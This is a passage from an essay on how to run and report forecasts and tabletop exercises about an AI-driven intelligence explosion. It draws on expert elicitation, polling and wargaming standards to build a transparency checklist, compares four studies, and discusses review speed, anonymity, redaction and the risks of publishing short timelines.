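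Empirical control is the hardest principle to apply to an unprecedented event. Cooke and Goossens ask for at least ten seed questions and suggest using unpublished measurements made at a different scale, such as over shorter distances, but it is unclear what a small-scale intelligence explosion would be. Seed questions can also come from a neighbouring field, though Cooke and Goossens acknowledge no direct proof that people who do well on those also do well on the questions of interest.

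The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) gives more detailed instructions. One group defines the problem, another chooses the experts and the method, and a third questions the experts. The final record includes the selection procedure, the training, the experts' anonymised reasons and any complaints from participants about the result. But the guidance covers the numbers that go into a risk model, not the choice of model. Experts on automated AI research disagree about the model itself, for instance about whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration, so an organiser could follow every instruction and still miss the main dispute.

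The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR)'s *Disclosure Standards*, revised in June 2026, require pollsters to publish the sponsor, exact wording, recruitment method, payments, dates, weighting and any use of AI at the same time as the results. Pollsters have 30 days to answer requests for further details, such as participation rates, and can hold back the data set for up to a year. A year is too long for a subject in which AI overtook one of LEAP's forecasts within weeks. The rules also don't cover accuracy, so complying with them doesn't show that a panel forecasts well.

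Advice on wargames, the military counterparts of tabletop exercises, is less prescriptive. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* is explicitly not a checklist, and the US Army War College (2015) calls wargaming more an art than a science. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) found that scholars had little guidance on using the method.

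Air University's *The Structure of Wargaming* tells organisers to disclose the decisions that shaped a game, starting with their first conversation with the sponsor, and to record what players did, why, and what happened as a result. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* keeps an archive of designs and data so that other researchers can replicate games. These practices would help readers understand a game about an intelligence explosion, but not judge how likely its opening situation is.

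### A checklist for automated AI research

The list below combines these rules and extends them where they fall short. The last four items are for exercises.

1. Fix the questions and the analysis in advance, and publish the dated plan. In the earlier example of five experts, the choice of formula alone moved the forecast from 17.7% to 0.2%, so an organiser who chooses after seeing the answers can choose the result. Cooke and Goossens add that people who accept a method beforehand cannot easily reject its results later. EFSA has separate guidance on writing such plans.
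2. Publish the full wording, including background information, answer options, question order and any instructions to an AI. Small differences can matter enormously, as the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey suggests. AAPOR generally lets pollsters withhold questions whose results they do not release. On this subject organisers should publish those too, so that readers can tell whether unwelcome results are missing.
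3. Report how many people received an invitation, how many answered and how the organisers found them. In Field and colleagues' interviews, the worried researchers were 80% of those interviewed but 11% of those invited. AAPOR also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for human respondents, so forecasts from AI need a separate label.
4. Disclose interests and funding. AAPOR requires the name of the sponsor and the original source of the money. Readers also need to know about the experts' employers, their shares in AI companies and any forecasts they have already defended in public.
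5. Publish individual answers and reasons without names. Readers can then see whether a median hides two camps, and whether each person's probabilities are consistent.
6. Show the results under several aggregation methods, with the one chosen in advance as the headline. Someone who makes different assumptions about the experts can then see whether they change the conclusion.
7. Score the panel on questions with known answers, and compare it with a simple rule such as extending the current trend. If no scores exist, the organisers should say so, because readers may otherwise mistake impressive job titles for a record of accuracy.
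8. Give the date of every answer. About two-thirds of AI Digest's participants answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, so the earlier and later forecasts rested on different evidence.
9. Commission an outside review and publish it. METR released both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see what the reviewers had objected to as well as the improved version.
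10. Adopt a corrections policy. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers must correct a public error in a forum as similar as possible to the one where it appeared. If a wrong figure went out in a newsletter, changing a footnote in the report is not enough.
11. State the exercise's premise and who chose it. A game that opens with a stolen model is no evidence that theft is likely.
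12. Log every ruling, with the reason and any odds. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, warns that the people who decide outcomes often work under time pressure and "in a black box", and sometimes push a game where they want it to go.
13. Report every run, including trials and abandoned games. If organisers describe only the three runs out of ten that ended in war, readers will think war was the usual result. Even a complete count is not a probability, and War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises anyone who wants a number to use another method.
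14. Record dissent. Players may think that a ruling was absurd or that the official lessons are wrong, and a summary written by the organisers can easily leave this out.

### Four studies compared with the list

The table applies the main items to a panel, a staff survey, a set of scenarios and an exercise.

| | LEAP | Anthropic's staff survey, February 2026 | CFG's scenarios | Intelligence Rising |
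|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Resolution criteria | Answer options, but Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers | Little, since the team decided which futures to drop during the project | Rules and a record form, which facilitators completed for 17 of 43 games |
| Wording or premise | Detailed questions and background | Wording that favoured reassuring answers | Definitions of all the factors considered, one of them inconsistent | AI progress faster than the designers expected |
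| Who took part | Response rates by group | 16 employees | CFG's team, with comments from outside experts | Players mostly in Britain and the United States |
| Interests | Funder named, ties to effective altruism counted | Everyone worked for the company under assessment | Relevance to policy influenced which futures the team kept | Facilitators helped design the game and write the paper |
| Summary of answers | Medians, means and reweighted results | One missing answer counted as a no | No probabilities | Facilitators' impressions |
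| Something to score | Many short-range questions | A key question whose lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Yearly indicators | No forecasts |
| Outside review | Critics found an error after publication, and the organisers corrected it | METR, using non-public material | Experts commented before publication | Separate evaluation planned |

LEAP does best, but it misreported one of its most important results. A colleague might have caught the mistake in minutes by comparing the summary with the original question. Organisers should make that comparison even if they have no time for other checks.

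The inconsistency in CFG's definitions is harder to spot. Its list of factors defines a narrow US lead over China as less than a year. But when CFG explains why it dropped some futures that combined a narrow lead with one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, it defines a narrow lead as *at least* a year. Under that second definition the two conditions are compatible, so there would be no reason to drop those futures. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but it concerns which futures policymakers saw. Readers can find it only because CFG published its definitions and reasons, which many scenario writers do not.

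The rows should not be added into a score. Anthropic's survey does badly on most of them, but the outside review exposed its faults. An undetected error in a study that looks more careful could do more damage.

### Speed against review

EFSA estimates that one round of a Delphi study takes five to ten weeks, including two to four weeks for the experts to answer. At that pace, a two-round study started on 5 November 2026, when METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, would take 10 to 20 weeks and finish in early 2027. Lifland and colleagues instead published new forecasts within five days. One of their methods gave February 2027 as the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, so a Delphi panel might have reported its forecast after the event had happened.

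They warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked readers to report any, but thought it very unlikely that such errors would undermine their main conclusions. An outside reviewer should make that kind of judgement, especially since an earlier model by some of the same people had a bug that shifted its median by about nine months. The review should happen before publication, because readers who repeat a striking date may never see a correction.

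Even when a forecast is urgent, a second person can rerun the calculation, compare the headline with the question asked and test how much the result depends on each assumption, all within a day. Organisers can also have the method reviewed in advance, so that only the new data need checking when news arrives. A panel that reports every quarter could spend months on its first review and a day on each update.

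If a forecast cannot wait for a full review, its organisers should label it as unreviewed, list the checks they skipped and name a date by which someone will complete them. This seems better than withholding the forecast when a decision is imminent. But a change of method should normally wait for a full review, because an error in it could affect every later forecast.

### Anonymity and hidden interests

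Experts may not speak freely if their employers can read their answers. Cooke and Goossens imagine a toxicologist at a drug company who replies, "if you want the company viewpoint, ask the president of the company". A researcher at an AI company who expects a dangerous acceleration has a similar reason to want anonymity, and so does an academic who fears sounding like a crackpot.

But anonymity also prevents readers from seeing whether the people who expect rapid progress are the ones who would profit from that belief. Cooke and Goossens recommend publishing a list of the experts' names and affiliations, with their answers listed separately under numbers. Reviewers, but not the public, can see which expert gave which answer. This protects candour while letting at least one outsider check whether the experts' forecasts match their interests.

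Publishing each expert's type of employer beside their answer would tell readers more, but it can identify people on a small panel. Simple averages can also reveal a person's answer. Suppose ten experts give a mean probability of 20%, and the report adds that the mean is 15% when the only expert who owns shares in an AI company is excluded. Readers can then work out that the shareholder said 65%, since 10 × 20 − 9 × 15 = 65.

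Publishing experts' written reasons could also reveal who they are, because an AI may be able to match the style to their public writing. AAPOR now tells researchers to consider what readily available AI tools can do before releasing information about participants. Organisers could paraphrase the reasons and ask the experts to approve the new text. EFSA requires this approval when organisers edit responses.

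For a large panel, organisers can publish separate results for people with and without a financial interest. For a small panel, they could ask a reviewer to report only whether the answers from experts with a financial interest differ enough to change the conclusion. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but that requires less trust than relying on ten unnamed experts whose interests nobody has checked.

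### Redaction and missing evidence

AI companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help a competitor do the same, even if the study was meant to warn about acceleration. If companies had to publish everything or nothing, they might also decide to share nothing with outside evaluators.

AAPOR allows pollsters to describe a proprietary method in general terms, and gives the example of an election poll that uses a secret formula to judge who is likely to vote. Readers can soon check how well that formula worked against the election result, but they may not be able to check a forecast of an intelligence explosion until it is too late to use the answer, so the evidence behind the forecast matters more.

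METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows that a reviewer can agree with a report's conclusion and still reveal that its evidence is weak. METR accepted the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Every reviewer with access to secret evidence could give one conclusion based on the public evidence and another based on all the evidence. The reviewer should also list the kinds of evidence the company withheld and say whether they made acceleration look more or less likely. If the company won't allow even that disclosure, readers should give the conclusion less weight.

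Redactions could also expire. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year, and publishing the redacted evidence then would still let people check the reviewer's judgment. The company and the reviewer should agree on the expiry date beforehand, since a company has little reason to volunteer embarrassing evidence later.

### The effects of publishing a short timeline

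A forecast that AI will soon automate its own research may change what people do. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for pausing or slowing development, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. In the same post, they warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. An official who already sees AI as a race with China could take the forecast as a reason to speed up.

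One argument for withholding forecasts of short timelines is that companies can respond to them more easily by speeding up than by pausing. A company can buy more chips on its own, but an effective pause may require its competitors to agree. One argument for publishing is that AI companies already have internal evidence about their own progress, so withholding forecasts would mostly leave the public and smaller governments uninformed and with less time to prepare. There is little direct evidence about which effect is larger. Researchers could gather some by showing officials randomly assigned forecasts and asking which policies they would support.

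Withholding forecasts also distorts the record. Suppose ten panels give median dates of 2027, 2028 and so on up to 2036, which average 2031.5. If the panels with the two earliest dates withhold their forecasts for fear of starting a race, the published average becomes 2032.5. Readers will think experts expect more time than they do, and nobody will be able to score the missing forecasts. Publishing only alarming results to encourage caution distorts the record in the opposite direction.

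Before organisers see the answers, they should decide whether to publish them. They can still leave out technical details that would help someone build a more powerful system, and brief governments a few days before publication. A forecast should rarely need such details, because no one can learn how to automate research from a date and a probability.

Organisers can control how they present a short timeline more easily than they can control its effects. Lifland and colleagues titled their post *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The title omits the condition and sounds more certain than the forecasts, and many people will read only the title. A headline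 such as "Superhuman AI researchers likely in 2027 unless development slows" would be just as urgent while making clear that the date depends partly on people's decisions.
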